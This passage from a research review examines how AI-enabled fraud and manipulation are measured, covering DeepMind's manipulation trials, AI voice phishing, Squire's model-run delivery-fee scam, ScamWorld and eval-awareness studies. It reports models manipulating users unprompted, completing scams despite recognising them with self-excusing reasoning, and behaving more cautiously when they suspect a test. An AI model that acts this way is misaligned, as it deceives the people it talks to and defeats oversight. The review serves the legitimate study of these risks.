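A much larger study followed in March 2026. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people: 3,749 in the United States, 3,590 in the United Kingdom and 2,762 in India. Its nine experiments covered public policy, personal finance and health, with one experiment on each subject in each country.

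The researchers distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion. Someone who persuades rationally offers facts and reasons and leaves the other person free to weigh them, whereas a manipulator gets around that person's reasoning, for example by exaggerating a danger or exploiting a bias. On this view, manipulation is wrong in itself, even if it fails, and may do further damage if it succeeds. The researchers therefore measure both propensity (how often a model uses manipulative techniques) and efficacy (how often people change their beliefs or behaviour). They argue that only studies with people can measure efficacy, because manipulation works only if a person changes their mind.

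Participants first rated their view on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then assigned them at random to one of three groups of roughly equal size:

- One group talked to an AI that had a covert goal, such as winning support for a policy, and instructions to use specific manipulative techniques.
- Another talked to an AI with the same kind of covert goal but no instruction to manipulate. Its instructions ruled out inventing information or deceiving the participant.
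- A comparison group read information cards and did not talk to an AI.

The conversations lasted at least five exchanges. The cards were slanted too, so the comparison measures what a conversation with a partisan AI adds to partisan reading material. Afterwards, participants rated their view again and faced two decisions, one involving money. The study ended with a debriefing video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz to check their understanding.

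### Small stakes that seemed real

Akbulut and colleagues used small sums that the participants believed were theirs to lose.

| Subject | What the AI or the cards promoted | What participants could do with their money |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Support for a national policy, or opposition to it | Donate some or all of a $3 bonus to a civic non-profit |
| Finance | A stable investment fund or a risky one | Keep an extra $1, or stake some or all of it on the portfolio they had just chosen |
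| Health | One of two supplements for sleep, digestion or inflammation | Give up part or all of a bonus for a trial of three to seven days |

British and Indian participants had similar choices in pounds and rupees. The researchers had invented the non-profits, the funds and the supplements. They blocked participants in the policy study from leaving the browser window, so that nobody could look up the non-profit. In the other decision, which cost nothing, participants could sign a petition or ask to consult a financial or health adviser.

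In an earlier experiment for the Ontario Securities Commission, a financial regulator, over 2,000 Canadians divided an imaginary $10,000 among six investment opportunities on a simulated social media site (*Artificial Intelligence and Retail Investing*, 2024). Some offers were legitimate, some were conventional scams and some were scams that the researchers had enhanced with widely available AI tools. Participants put 22% more into the AI-enhanced scams than into the conventional ones. A short lesson on scams beforehand reduced investment in fraudulent offers by 10%, and a simulated browser plug-in that flagged risky offers reduced it by 31%. The experiment was closer to real fraud than DeepMind's in one respect, because participants chose between genuine and fraudulent offers. But they had no financial reason to be careful with imaginary money, and the scams were only advertisements, so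 participants could not converse with a scammer.

DeepMind's use of a real bonus is an improvement, although losing a dollar is much less serious than losing one's savings. It is also unclear whether staking the dollar was a mistake. The investment could double, keep its value or halve. If those outcomes were equally likely, a staked dollar would be worth about $1.17 on average, and a sensible person might well take the bet. Akbulut and colleagues treat such choices as a stand-in for harm and note that low-level harm to individuals can add up across a society. The experiment shows whether an AI can influence people's decisions, but it leaves open the harder question of whether an AI can lead people to do something plainly bad for them, which matters more for fraud.

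### Where the AI changed minds

The results varied considerably between the three subjects. The table gives the share of people who switched sides, among those who initially opposed what the AI or the cards promoted, and the share of all participants who committed money. The percentages come from the counts that Akbulut and colleagues published.

| Outcome | Cards | AI with covert goal only | AI with instructions to manipulate |
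|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: switched sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: switched sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: staked the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: switched sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The AI changed people's opinions more easily than what they did with their bonus. Its effect on the bonus was statistically significant only in finance, where the AI instructed to manipulate beat the cards by 10 percentage points (95% interval 6 to 14). Even this result is hard to interpret, because it counts everyone who staked money on the portfolio they had settled on. A participant might have done so because the AI had manipulated them, or because talking about investments had made them more confident. The researchers suggest that conversation helped people engage with the technical details.

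In the policy experiments, about 40% of participants who talked to either AI signed a petition, compared with 34% of those who read the cards. The small difference in donations could be due to chance.

Akbulut and colleagues conclude that the AI was most effective in finance, less so in policy and least in health. They report the effect as an odds ratio, which can make a change look larger than it is. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who showed it divided by the number who did not. In finance, among people who started out neutral or on the AI's side, the odds of moving much further toward that side were 4.76 times as high with the manipulative AI as with the cards. The share of people who did so was 17% with the cards and 49% with the manipulative AI, or just under three times as high.

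The ranking of the three subjects also depends heavily on the cards. The finance cards strengthened the views of 17% of readers, compared with 47% for policy and 58% for health. With the manipulative AI, the figures were 49% in finance, 56% in policy and 59% in health, which is the reverse of the researchers' order. The AI looks strongest in finance when compared with the cards because the finance cards were so weak. The researchers acknowledge that differences between the cards may explain part of the pattern. They presented the health cards as reviews from a focus group, which may have appealed to people more than the analysts' opinions on the finance cards.

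In the health experiments, the version of the AI with only a covert goal strengthened fewer people's views than the cards did (50% against 58%). Participants found the AI more repetitive and less helpful on health than on the other subjects. The researchers suspect that Gemini's built-in caution about medical topics made it less engaging.

### Manipulating more often and succeeding more often

To measure propensity, Akbulut and colleagues counted eight manipulative cues in the policy conversations:

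- appeals to fear
- appeals to guilt
- turning people against an outside group
- casting doubt on other people and institutions
- casting doubt on the participant's own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

A second language model rated every reply and found at least one cue in 30.3% of those from the AI instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8% of those from the AI given only a covert goal. A model that has a goal of persuading someone can evidently manipulate them without being told to.

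In the policy experiments, the AI that manipulated over three times as often did not reliably change more minds. With that AI, 49% of opponents switched sides, compared with 46% with the less manipulative one. The data are compatible with anything from an advantage of about 2 points for the less manipulative AI to about 10 points for the more manipulative one. The extra manipulation may therefore have helped, but any benefit was modest at most.

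The individual cues had mixed associations with success. Participants were more likely to change their beliefs in conversations where the AI maligned an outside group or cast doubt on other people and institutions, and less likely where it appealed to fear or guilt. Such appeals may put people off, or the AI may have used them when a participant was already resisting. The correlations cannot distinguish between these explanations, and the researchers did not correct them for the number of comparisons.

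The counts are approximate. The rating model matched experts on about 95% of clear examples, but matched human raters on only 57% of deliberately difficult ones. Experts and laypeople also disagreed with each other about the difficult examples. Such errors tend to hide real relationships, so the link between cues and success might be stronger than it appears.

The claim that more manipulation does not bring more success also has less support outside politics. In health, the AI told to manipulate people persuaded 55% of opponents, compared with 41% for the other AI. In finance, it strengthened more people's existing views (49% against 42%). Since the researchers counted cues only in the policy conversations, nobody knows whether manipulative replies or something else in the instructions produced these differences.

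Even with these doubts, there is good reason to measure propensity and efficacy separately. A company that reduced the number of manipulative replies would reduce one kind of wrong, but it could not assume that its model had become less able to change people's minds. A fraudster cares only about whether the victim pays, and friendly, apparently honest conversation may be the best way to get the money, as it seems to have been for the AI partner in the WhatsApp study.

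The experiments by Akbulut and colleagues also support using real people. When they replaced the participants with a language model playing their part, the share of replies with manipulative cues roughly doubled, to 64.5% with instructions to manipulate and 22.3% without. They think simulated participants behave differently in conversation from real ones.

### How far DeepMind's results reach

Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that an online study gives them control but is "necessarily removed from real-world settings", and that no participant comes to real harm. They tested only text conversations between one person and one AI. They did not study highly personalised attempts to exploit vulnerable people, or the use of AI to write material for a human manipulator. They list companionship and romance among the subjects for future work.

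Those are serious gaps for research on fraud. A romance-baiting victim talks for weeks to someone who seems to know and care about them, while DeepMind's participants knew they were talking to a chatbot and could stop after five exchanges.

The study's own findings are a further reason for caution. Results differed between topics and between countries. Participants in India were more likely than the others to commit to action on policy and health, both in principle and with money, even though fewer of them had strengthened their views. The British and American results were closer, but Americans were more likely to donate. If results do not carry over from health to finance, or from Britain to India, they are weak evidence of how often a fake investment adviser would succeed. The study is better evidence that an AI can shift opinions and small decisions in a single sitting, which it showed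 with far more participants than any study of AI-run scams.

### Scams by telephone

Voice phishing, or "vishing", has traditionally needed a human caller for every victim. AI can now hold the conversation itself. Researchers have tested this by observing what volunteers do on the telephone and by asking people what they would do.

*On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that observed the actions of 240 volunteers recruited through Prolific. All had agreed in general to take part in studies involving deception. Each played a secretary at an invented company and had a file of company information, some of it confidential. The volunteers then took three telephone calls without knowing that the callers were AI. Two of the calls were innocent. In the other, which could come first, second or third, the caller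 tried to extract the chief executive's direct number, the secretary's password or the secretary's social security number. All the information was fictitious, so the call could run to its end without harming anyone.

Of the 240 volunteers, 124 (52%) gave the information away. The rate depended on how much the researchers had told them about the danger. Among the 60 told only to act professionally, 46 (77%) disclosed it. In the most strongly warned group, who knew that the company had already suffered such attacks, 20 of 60 (33%) still did. The researchers ran the groups one after another instead of assigning people to them at random, but differences in recruitment are unlikely to explain a fall this steep. They estimated that a successful call cost between $0.50 and $1.16.

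These volunteers did act, since they spoke a password aloud to a caller who wanted it. But the password was invented, and their role was to be helpful on the telephone. People might guard their own details more carefully. Figueiredo and colleagues accept that the rates do not translate directly to the real world. The experiment also had no human callers for comparison, so it does not measure uplift.

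In a much larger study, *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2026) asked 4,100 American adults to hear a recording of a scam call or read a transcript, then say whether they would comply. Across five kinds of scam, 16.5% said they would comply or were unsure. The figure was 36% for calls that seemed to come from a relative in distress. Participants were judging a call to somebody else, without the pressure of a caller waiting for an answer. As with Hofling's nurses, what people say they would do may be a poor guide to what they do.

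The survey is more useful for comparing voices. Participants rated some AI voices about as persuasive as human ones, and persuasiveness predicted compliance better than anything else the researchers measured. Other work suggests that listeners would struggle to protect themselves by recognizing AI voices. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 people on 16 short scam recordings, and they correctly identified the speaker as human or AI only 37.5% of the time, worse than guessing. Participants in that experiment did not have to decide whether to comply.

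Heiding and colleagues conclude that the main danger of current AI voice scams is their low cost, since several of the AI systems could profit from calls that would lose money if a human on American wages made them. But a scam's profit depends on how many people actually pay, and the survey recorded only what people said they would do.

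## The case for testing AI without human targets

Some questions about AI and fraud concern only the model's behavior, so researchers can answer them without deceiving anyone. To find out whether a model will help plan a romance scam, or hold the conversation itself, they can ask it to. They can repeat the request thousands of times and put it to each new model as it comes out. Anthropic, for example, runs simulated romance scams before every launch.

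### What models do for someone posing as a criminal

Mai and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute built the most detailed public test of this sort for fraud. It covered romance scams, identity theft, and impersonating a chief executive to make staff transfer money. For each crime, they imagined three offenders: a lone criminal without technical skills, a lone criminal with them, and an organised group. Each test was a conversation of twelve fixed requests, two for each of the six stages from planning to scaling up. Police and policy experts checked that the requests matched the way real offenders work.

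The team put the requests to 14 models, several of them set to different amounts of reasoning. This produced 20,088 distinct evaluations, and the team ran each one five times. Repetition matters because answers vary. In one run, a model refused a request because the conversation so far suggested criminal intent, and in another it answered the same request with technical details.

GPT-4.1 then graded the responses on two six-point scales that the team had developed with the experts. One measured how ready the material was for use in a crime, and the other measured how far the information went beyond what a web search would find. The share of responses that scored 3 is the remainder after subtracting the published figures for low and high scores.

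| Score | Usable material | Share | Information | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Refusal or generic information | 88.5% | Refusal or what a basic search would find | 67.5% |
| 3 | A tailored draft that needs more work | 5.9% | Better organised than manual research | 25.0% |
| 4–6 | Ready to use, up to tools that do the task | 5.6% | Detailed guidance, up to predictions of future developments | 7.5% |

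Mai and colleagues conclude that current models provide "relatively minimal uplift" for fraud unless the offender makes an extensive effort to get around their safeguards. According to the AI Security Institute's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*, a plain-language summary of the study, most responses carried about the same risk as a basic internet search. This is more accurate for the usable material in the responses than for the information, because almost a third of responses scored 3 or more for information, meaning the grader judged them more useful than a search. The baseline was also the experts' sense of what a person could find online rather than the results of actual searches, and Mai and colleagues acknowledge that a real comparison would strengthen their conclusions.

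The averages also matter less to a fraudster than the most helpful answer available. Half of the requests openly stated a criminal purpose, and models helped less with those than with requests that gave an innocent reason. Offenders can also choose their model. Two of the 14 models tested were "uncensored", meaning that someone had retrained a freely downloadable model to remove its safeguards. Of the responses from these two, 22.5% scored 4 or more for usable material, four times the overall rate. One was a version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model already dated at the time. When asked for realistic backstories for dating profiles, one of the two uncensored models gave a response graded ready to use.

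The Institute's summary attributes the high-scoring responses almost entirely to models with weakened or missing safeguards, which is hard to reconcile with the detailed figures. The two uncensored models accounted for only two of about 30 configurations. If the team tested every configuration equally, those two models produced about a quarter of the responses that scored 4 or more for usable material. Most of the ready-to-use material would then have come from the other models, though each produced it less often than the uncensored ones.

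The study covered only text, not cloned voices, fake photographs or video. It did not include expert attempts to defeat the safeguards, and its newest models date from 2025. It treated the AI as an adviser to a human criminal, with no victim and no agent carrying out the fraud on its own. Advice is probably less useful to romance-baiting syndicates, whose staff mostly find and befriend victims, than a model that talks to the victims itself.

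### A scam with a model on both sides

Squire (2026), in *I Do Intend to Deliver*, tested whether models would carry out a scam common on buy-and-sell websites, in which the seller offers an item for free, asks for a delivery fee in advance and never delivers. Squire, who works for the security company F-Secure, gave ten recent models plain instructions to play the seller, without calling the arrangement a scam. The same model also played the buyer, as one of four characters ranging from credulous to guarded. Each model had 30 conversations with each character, for a total of 1,200. There was no real listing, and no money moved.

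The buyer paid in advance in 737 conversations (61%), typically by the third turn. Grok refused in all 120 of its conversations. Claude Opus seldom refused, but in 88 of its 120 conversations it agreed that the buyer could wait until delivery to pay. This protects the buyer as well as a refusal would, so Squire recommends tracking what happens to the victim's money as well as counting refusals.

Models sometimes completed the scam even after recognising it. In 133 of the 737 paid conversations, the seller's reasoning or messages had identified the arrangement as a possible scam. Some models wrote reassurances about their own honesty. One reasoned that the sale was legitimate because "I do intend to deliver", although it had no furniture to deliver.

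The 61% is not an estimate of how many people would pay. Squire instructed the buyers to want the furniture and to pay once the seller met certain conditions, and told them they were in a simulation. Three of the characters paid in 87–92% of the conversations in which the seller went along with the scam, partly because their conditions were easy to meet. The guarded character, who wanted to know that the seller was traceable, paid in 21%. Because one model played both parts, it is also unclear whether a high rate reflects a persuasive seller or a gullible buyer.

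Model buyers can fail in ways that people would not. People ignore warnings too, but a model may do so because it mistakes the warning for a malicious attempt to override its instructions. In one conversation, Meta's model Muse stopped selling and warned the buyer not to send money. The buyer, also Muse, ignored the warning for this reason. The seller then returned to the scam, and the buyer paid.

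The cost figures depend less on how realistic the buyers were. Running both sides of all 1,200 conversations cost $18.12, or about 1.5 cents each. The smallest advance payment the seller asked for was $35, so one paying victim in 2,000 conversations of similar length would more than cover the cost of the model. A fraudster could therefore make money at a success rate far below 61%. This calculation leaves out the cost of fake accounts and moving the money, which Squire did not study, and real victims might need much longer conversations.

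### AI agents as the targets

In Squire's experiment the model buyer stands in for a person, but some targets of real fraud may now be AI agents that shop and make bookings for their users. In *ScamWorld*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied how such agents handle fraudulent websites. They rebuilt 363 scam sites from reported cases, in 26 languages, and hosted them on their own machines alongside 53 legitimate sites. They then gave agents running on six models ordinary errands, such as booking a rental. Because the payments were simulated, the researchers could let an agent complete the transaction instead of stopping it at a click.

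The scams deceived agents in 11% to 35% of runs, depending on the model. Agents complied in 28% of the scams that asked for a payment, but in only 2% of those that asked for passwords, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet. In 220 of the 492 runs where the agent was deceived (45%), it had mentioned a specific risk before taking the final step. Many agents justified going ahead by citing the user's request, treating an instruction to book a rental, for example, as permission to pay a deposit to a stranger.

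When Wu and colleagues also asked the agents directly whether each site was a scam, the agents correctly identified 97% of the scam sites, including 95% of those that had deceived them during an errand. An agent's answers about fraud were therefore a poor predictor of how it behaved while running an errand. Adding a one-sentence reminder to the errand instructions that some websites may be scams lowered the deception rate by 24 percentage points in the three models that received it.

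The study had no human participants for comparison, so it cannot show whether people would be safer doing their own shopping. The researchers also made sure every site displayed a telltale sign of fraud before the final step, adding one themselves on about half of the sites. Real scam sites may have fewer signs for an agent to notice.

### Models that suspect a test

Volunteers may behave differently when they know they are in a study, and models may do the same when a prompt looks like a test. If a model responds more cautiously to such prompts, researchers will underestimate how much it would help a real criminal.

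Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, measured how closely a model's suspicion of being tested is associated with refusal. They sent 55 harmful requests to the open model Qwen3-32B, 500 times each, and examined its reasoning before each answer. The refusal rate varied with the kind of test suspected. It was 34.7% when the reasoning did not mention a test, 79.8% when it mentioned that the user might be testing the model's safety, and 42.6% when it mentioned a test of the model's abilities.

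These figures do not show that suspicion caused the refusals, because a blatantly harmful request may both look more like a test and be easier to refuse. Zhuang and Aranguri also picked the 55 requests that provoked the most suspicion, so the problem may be smaller with ordinary requests.

In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) identified the neurons (individual units of the network) whose activity changed most when a model wrote about being tested, and held them at their usual level. With 5,000 neurons fixed, written suspicion almost disappeared. In the model QwQ-32B, refusals also fell, but the loss of written suspicion explained only 4–10% of the fall. About half of the fall came from the same neurons contributing directly to refusal. Feng and colleagues conclude that suspicion and refusal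 partly share the same mechanism. The 45-point gap in refusals at Qwen therefore probably overstates the effect of writing down a suspicion by itself, although unwritten suspicion could still matter.

Neither experiment was about fraud, but Squire's data allow a rough check. Of the 934 conversations in which the seller's reasoning was readable, 90 contained some suspicion that the situation was staged. Even if all 90 would otherwise have ended in payment, the overall payment rate would have risen only from 61% to 69%. Kimi was one of the two models that voiced suspicion most often, yet it took payment in 99 of its 120 conversations. Squire assesses the effect on the results as slight. That seems reasonable for suspicion that the models expressed, but the reasoning was missing or encrypted in the other 266 conversations.

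In ScamWorld, telling agents that their payments were real and irreversible changed the deception rate by only one percentage point. This is mildly reassuring, though the agents may not have believed what they were told.

### Asking people to rate the messages

Another way to avoid deceiving anyone is to use people as judges. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* had AI write emails based on strangers' public Instagram posts. Instead of sending the emails to those people, the study paid 70 other Americans $5 each to rate screenshots. One group saw AI-written spear phishing, the other saw real phishing emails from an industry database, and both saw harmless office emails.

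On average, people found the AI-written phishing emails slightly less suspicious than harmless office emails. On a suspicion scale from 1 to 5, the AI-written emails averaged 2.75 and the real phishing emails averaged 4.44. The harmless emails averaged 3.11 in the group that saw the AI-written emails and 2.83 in the other group.

The result is striking, but the comparison may make the AI look better than it is. The database contains only reported phishing, so it probably has too many clumsy attempts and too few of the ones that went unnoticed. The harmless emails came from the archives of the energy company Enron and may have looked odd to strangers who didn't know the context. Although nothing was wrong with them, they scored near the middle of the scale, which suggests that the raters were also looking for faults.

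The raters also could not check the personal details. An AI-written email typically used only one or two facts from the person's posts, and the model invented most of the other names and places. The details look convincing to a rater, but the person they describe might notice that many are false, or might be so struck by a true one that they overlook the rest. The ratings can't show which would happen more often.

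Even if the emails were perfectly matched, rating an email would still differ from deciding whether to click on it. Raters have to consider whether a message is suspicious and lose nothing if they are wrong, while recipients may never consider it because they are busy or want what the email offers. Ratings could underestimate clicks, because people may be more careful when rating than in their inbox, or overestimate them, because a message that looks harmless may not interest anyone. Ratings can help researchers choose which of several messages deserves further study, but researchers cannot convert a suspicion score of 2.75 into a click rate, let alone an estimate of losses.

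### Whether manipulation can be measured without a person

Akbulut and colleagues make the most fundamental objection to testing models on their own. They call manipulation "dyadic", meaning it happens between two parties. Grading the model's words cannot show whether an attempt would succeed, and a simulated person helps only as far as it behaves like a real one. Their model used manipulative cues more often with simulated participants than with real ones.

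*The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* (2026), which pairs scammer models with victim models, describes the method as safe, scalable and reproducible. It also warns that language models cannot fully imitate people's emotions or their actions outside the chat, such as calling a relative. The simulated victims also do not reflect how susceptibility varies with age or financial knowledge.

Akbulut and colleagues point out that if manipulative behaviour strongly predicted changes in people's beliefs or actions, developers could measure the behaviour before release and use it to estimate the effect. Their experiments did not find a consistent link, so counting manipulative replies cannot replace observing people.

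Proponents reply that experiments on people cannot keep up with new models. Akbulut and colleagues needed 10,101 participants to test one model. The week-long WhatsApp study tested an agent on just 22 people, and its main model was no longer available by the time WIRED reported the results. Squire compared ten models for very little money, and anyone can run the same conversations on the next ten. A developer that waited for a large human study of every new version would often get the results after that version had been replaced.

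Cost is a good reason to test models without people, but it doesn't make the results stronger evidence. Researchers can establish without volunteers that a model reliably refuses to run a scam, and such a model can't deceive anyone with it. If a model agrees, the number of victims depends on how people respond, which researchers can't determine from a grade or a simulated payment. Simulations and human experiments would be more useful together if researchers tested the same models on both simulated buyers and volunteers. If the models ranked in the same order with both groups, developers could use simulations to screen each release and save human experiments for models that scored unusually high.

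## Does the stopping point predict real losses?

A click on a harmless link costs nobody anything, and simple arithmetic shows how much researchers have to assume when they count clicks in place of losses. The total harm of a fraud campaign is

H = N × p × q × L

where N is the number of people the offender contacts, p is the chance that one of them reaches the stopping point, q is the chance that someone who gets that far goes on to lose money, and L is the average loss. A truncated-harm study measures only p. Heiding and colleagues, for example, counted the people who clicked on their AI-written emails, but nobody knows how many of those people would have lost money.

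The cases below are invented. In each, a scammer emails 10,000 people, and every victim loses $1,000.

| Invented case | People who click | Share of clickers who lose money | Victims | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scam | 400 (4%) | 5% | 20 | $20,000 |
| AI writes the email, and the extra clickers drop out | 1,000 (10%) | 2% | 20 | $20,000 |
| AI writes the email and also talks to the people who click | 1,000 (10%) | 10% | 100 | $100,000 |
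| AI only talks to the people who click | 400 (4%) | 10% | 40 | $40,000 |

A study of clicks finds that AI made the scam 2.5 times as effective even if the extra clickers drop out and losses do not change. The better email may have attracted 600 people who were just curious and left when they saw a payment page. When AI also handles the conversation, losses rise fivefold, and the study understates the effect by half. When AI handles only the conversation, losses double, but the study finds no effect.

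The example holds N and L constant, but AI could also let offenders contact more people at lower cost or help them judge how much each victim can pay.

### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers face the same problem when the outcome they care about is rare or slow to appear. In a cancer trial, they may record whether tumours shrink instead of waiting for enough patients to die. Shrinkage is called a surrogate endpoint, and death is the true endpoint.

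Measuring an earlier outcome can make a study faster or smaller, and the saving would be large in fraud research too. Researchers need about 280 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the click rate from 4% to 10%. If 5% of clickers in both groups lose money, the share of victims rises from 0.2% to 0.5%, and detecting that rise takes about 6,100 people in each group. Measuring losses would also raise ethical questions.

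A treatment can improve a surrogate measure and still worsen the real outcome. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes a drug that reduced ventricular arrhythmias, which are disturbances of the heart's rhythm. Patients with these arrhythmias were more likely to die of heart disease, so the drug looked beneficial and won approval. Later trials found that it significantly increased the risk of cardiac death.

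The statistician Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, set out a condition for trusting a surrogate. Once researchers know a patient's surrogate outcome, knowing which treatment the patient received must tell them nothing more about the true endpoint. The surrogate must also predict the true endpoint to some degree. Prentice wrote the condition for death rates over time, but a simpler version is enough for a scam that starts with a link:

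P(loss | click, AI-written email) = P(loss | click, human-written email)

In other words, q must be the same for both emails. If it is, and nobody can lose money without clicking, the number of victims is proportional to the number of clicks, so 2.5 times the clicks means 2.5 times the victims. All three AI cases in the invented example break this condition, because q changes from 5% to 2% or 10%.

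*Prentice Criteria*, in the Encyclopedia of Cancer, describes the requirement as a single pathway from the treatment, through the surrogate, to the true endpoint. Prentice gives examples of treatments that take another route, such as a cancer drug that might shrink tumours as often as a second drug but have life-threatening side effects. In fraud, an AI model that keeps talking to people after they click has another route to their money.

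Whether a surrogate is valid therefore depends on which treatments are being compared. Prentice notes that blood pressure might be a suitable surrogate for heart disease when comparing two blood-pressure drugs, but probably not when comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. Similarly, clicks may be a fair basis for comparing two emails that lead to the same fake login page, but they are a poor basis for comparing a romance scam run by people with one run by a model, because most of the difference would come after the click.

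Prentice's discussion of breast-cancer screening shows how hard it is to choose the right stopping point. Researchers wanted to use diagnoses of "advanced" cancer instead of deaths. The definition had to be broad enough that women outside it had little risk of dying of the disease, but narrow enough that women inside it faced the same risk whether or not they had been screened. For a scam that depends on a link, a click is easily broad enough. It meets the second requirement much less well, because the people who click range from the merely curious to those about to pay.

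*Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, a guideline for medical researchers, calls Prentice's criteria conceptually important "but of limited usefulness in practice". One difficulty is that checking them requires the true-endpoint data that researchers use a surrogate to avoid collecting. The guideline also describes a later approach, which requires that a treatment affect the true endpoint only if it has affected the surrogate. Someone who would have clicked on either email, but who pays only because a model answered their doubts, would violate this rule too.

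A higher average trust score in the WhatsApp study also may not mean more victims. *Does the Prentice criterion validate surrogate endpoints?* points out that an effect on the surrogate does not guarantee an effect on the true endpoint, even when the criterion holds. Suppose that only people who trust their partner completely, at 5 out of 5, would ever send money. A partner who raised many people from 2 to 3 but lowered a few from 5 to 4 would have a higher average score and fewer victims.

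### Milgram's data and Burger's stopping point

In one well-known case in psychology, a researcher chose a stopping point because data on the later steps already existed. The data came from Stanley Milgram's experiments in the 1960s, in which an experimenter told volunteers to give another person, the "learner", electric shocks of increasing strength. The volunteers did not know the shocks were fake, and Milgram let them continue to 450 volts. The distress this could cause made the experiment very hard to repeat.

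Jerry Burger of Santa Clara University found a partial solution in 2009. According to the British Psychological Society, Burger noticed that 79% of Milgram's participants who went past 150 volts, where the learner first called out in distress, continued all the way to 450. Burger therefore stopped the new experiment at 150 volts, when 70% of participants were willing to go on, compared with 82.5% of Milgram's.

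Burger measured p, the share of participants who were willing to continue past 150 volts, and took q, the share of those who went on to the end, from Milgram. For Milgram's participants, 0.825 × 0.79 gives 65% who went to the end. For Burger's, 0.70 × 0.79 gives an estimated 55%, assuming they would have behaved after 150 volts as Milgram's participants did more than forty years earlier. If only 60% of those who passed 150 volts had continued to the end, the figure would be 42%.

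In *Reflections on “Replicating Milgram” (Burger, 2009)*, the psychologist Miller calls this the "150-volt solution" and says it could allow research that had largely stopped to resume. He also describes a second condition, in which seeing someone else defy the experimenter did not significantly reduce participants' obedience. But Burger could only observe this effect up to 150 volts, and the 79% came from people who had seen no such defiance. A participant who had watched someone refuse might have carried on at first and stopped later. The borrowed q is therefore more reliable for the condition that copied Milgram's than for the one that added a defiant person.

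No fraud researcher has anything like Milgram's complete runs, because a complete run would end with somebody losing money. The closest studies follow people for a few steps after they click.

### Following spam to the checkout

In *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) measured how often real spam led to a sale. They infiltrated Storm, a network of hijacked computers that criminals used to send spam. They changed the links in some of the messages so that anyone who clicked reached a harmless copy of the criminals' website.

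One campaign advertised an online pharmacy. Visitors to the copy of the site could browse and fill a shopping basket, but clicking "Checkout" brought up an error page before they could enter any personal or payment details. The other two campaigns, one of them timed for April Fool's Day, tried to get people to install Storm's malware by presenting it as a program for viewing an electronic postcard. Kanich and colleagues replaced the malware with a program that only sent a short signal to their own server.

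| Campaign | Emails sent | Visits | Visits per million emails | Visitors who went on | Share of visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy | 347.6 million | 10,522 | 30 | 28 tried to pay | 0.27% |
| Postcard | 83.7 million | 3,827 | 46 | 316 ran the program | 8.3% |
| April Fool | 40.1 million | 2,721 | 68 | 225 ran the program | 8.3% |

Per million emails sent, the postcard emails drew about 1.5 times as many visits as the pharmacy emails, but about 47 times as many people took the final step. For the postcard emails, that step was running a free program, which is a much smaller commitment than buying drugs, so click rates are a poor way to compare different scams.

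The April Fool postcard emails drew nearly 50% more visits per million than the earlier postcard emails, and the same share of visitors went on to run the program. Both campaigns led to the same imitation postcard site. Clicks predicted the final step almost perfectly, as Prentice's condition would require. This is only one pair of campaigns, without random assignment, but it supports using clicks to compare messages when everything after the click is identical.

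The study also gives a practical reason to record later steps. Automated programs, such as those that security companies use to inspect suspicious links, made 87% of the non-image requests to the pharmacy site, and the researchers had to filter these out to estimate the number of human visitors. None of these programs tried to buy anything, so the count of 28 attempted purchases did not depend on the filtering. That count is small, though, and is consistent with a true average anywhere from 19 to 40.

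Kanich and colleagues say they could not confirm that the visitors who attempted a purchase would have completed the payment or that their cards would have worked. The count of people who ran the postcard program may be too low, because several antivirus companies began to recognise the harmless substitute within days.

### From a click to a password

Employers' phishing tests provide more recent data on the step after the click. *A Study of Different Awareness Campaigns in a Company* (2023) reports that 26% of participants clicked in a first exercise and 17% entered their data, so about two thirds of those who clicked went on to enter data. In the older Gartner survey, where people recalled their own behaviour, the equivalent share was about one in six. Estimates of q at this one step therefore range from about a sixth to two thirds, so researchers cannot apply a standard conversion factor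 to click rates.

*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) covers 19,341 employees and 17 simulated campaigns between 2016 and 2020. It reports that 12.47% clicked and 2.99% submitted credentials. The credential rate covers only the campaigns where it applied, so the two rates can't be used to calculate the share of clickers who submitted a password. Clicking depends partly on a person's stable habits as well as the message. Employees who clicked in one campaign had a 20% chance of clicking in the next, compared with 9% for those who had not. A click therefore helps predict another click, but predicting a loss is much harder.

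The choice of message also has a large influence on the failure rate. In *Pwning Phishing Training Through Scientific Lure Crafting*, Dameff and Mirian (2025) conclude from the eight-month trial at a health-care organisation that "[w]hoever controls the lures, controls the failure rate!" They want security researchers to adopt the standards of medical research, which would include asking whether the failure rate is a good surrogate for real losses.

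Counting submitted passwords instead of clicks can also produce errors. For data protection reasons, the company in *Phishing in Organizations* did not record whether the credentials employees typed were valid. Some employees may have recognised the trick and typed nonsense, so the study may overstate the number of dangerous actions. The Indiana researchers avoided this problem by checking each password. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* tracked data entry separately from clicks, without saving the credentials, and treated data entry as a key indicator of how severe an attack would be.

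In the master's thesis *Impact of AI Personalization on Email Clicks and Conversions*, Brachten (2025) tested AI's effect on both steps with a simulated phishing campaign at a professional services organisation. AI-personalised emails produced more clicks and more completed actions than generic emails sent in an earlier period. This is better evidence than clicks alone because it shows that the extra clickers did not all drop out at the next step. But changes in the staff, their training or the subject of the emails between the two periods could account for some of the difference.

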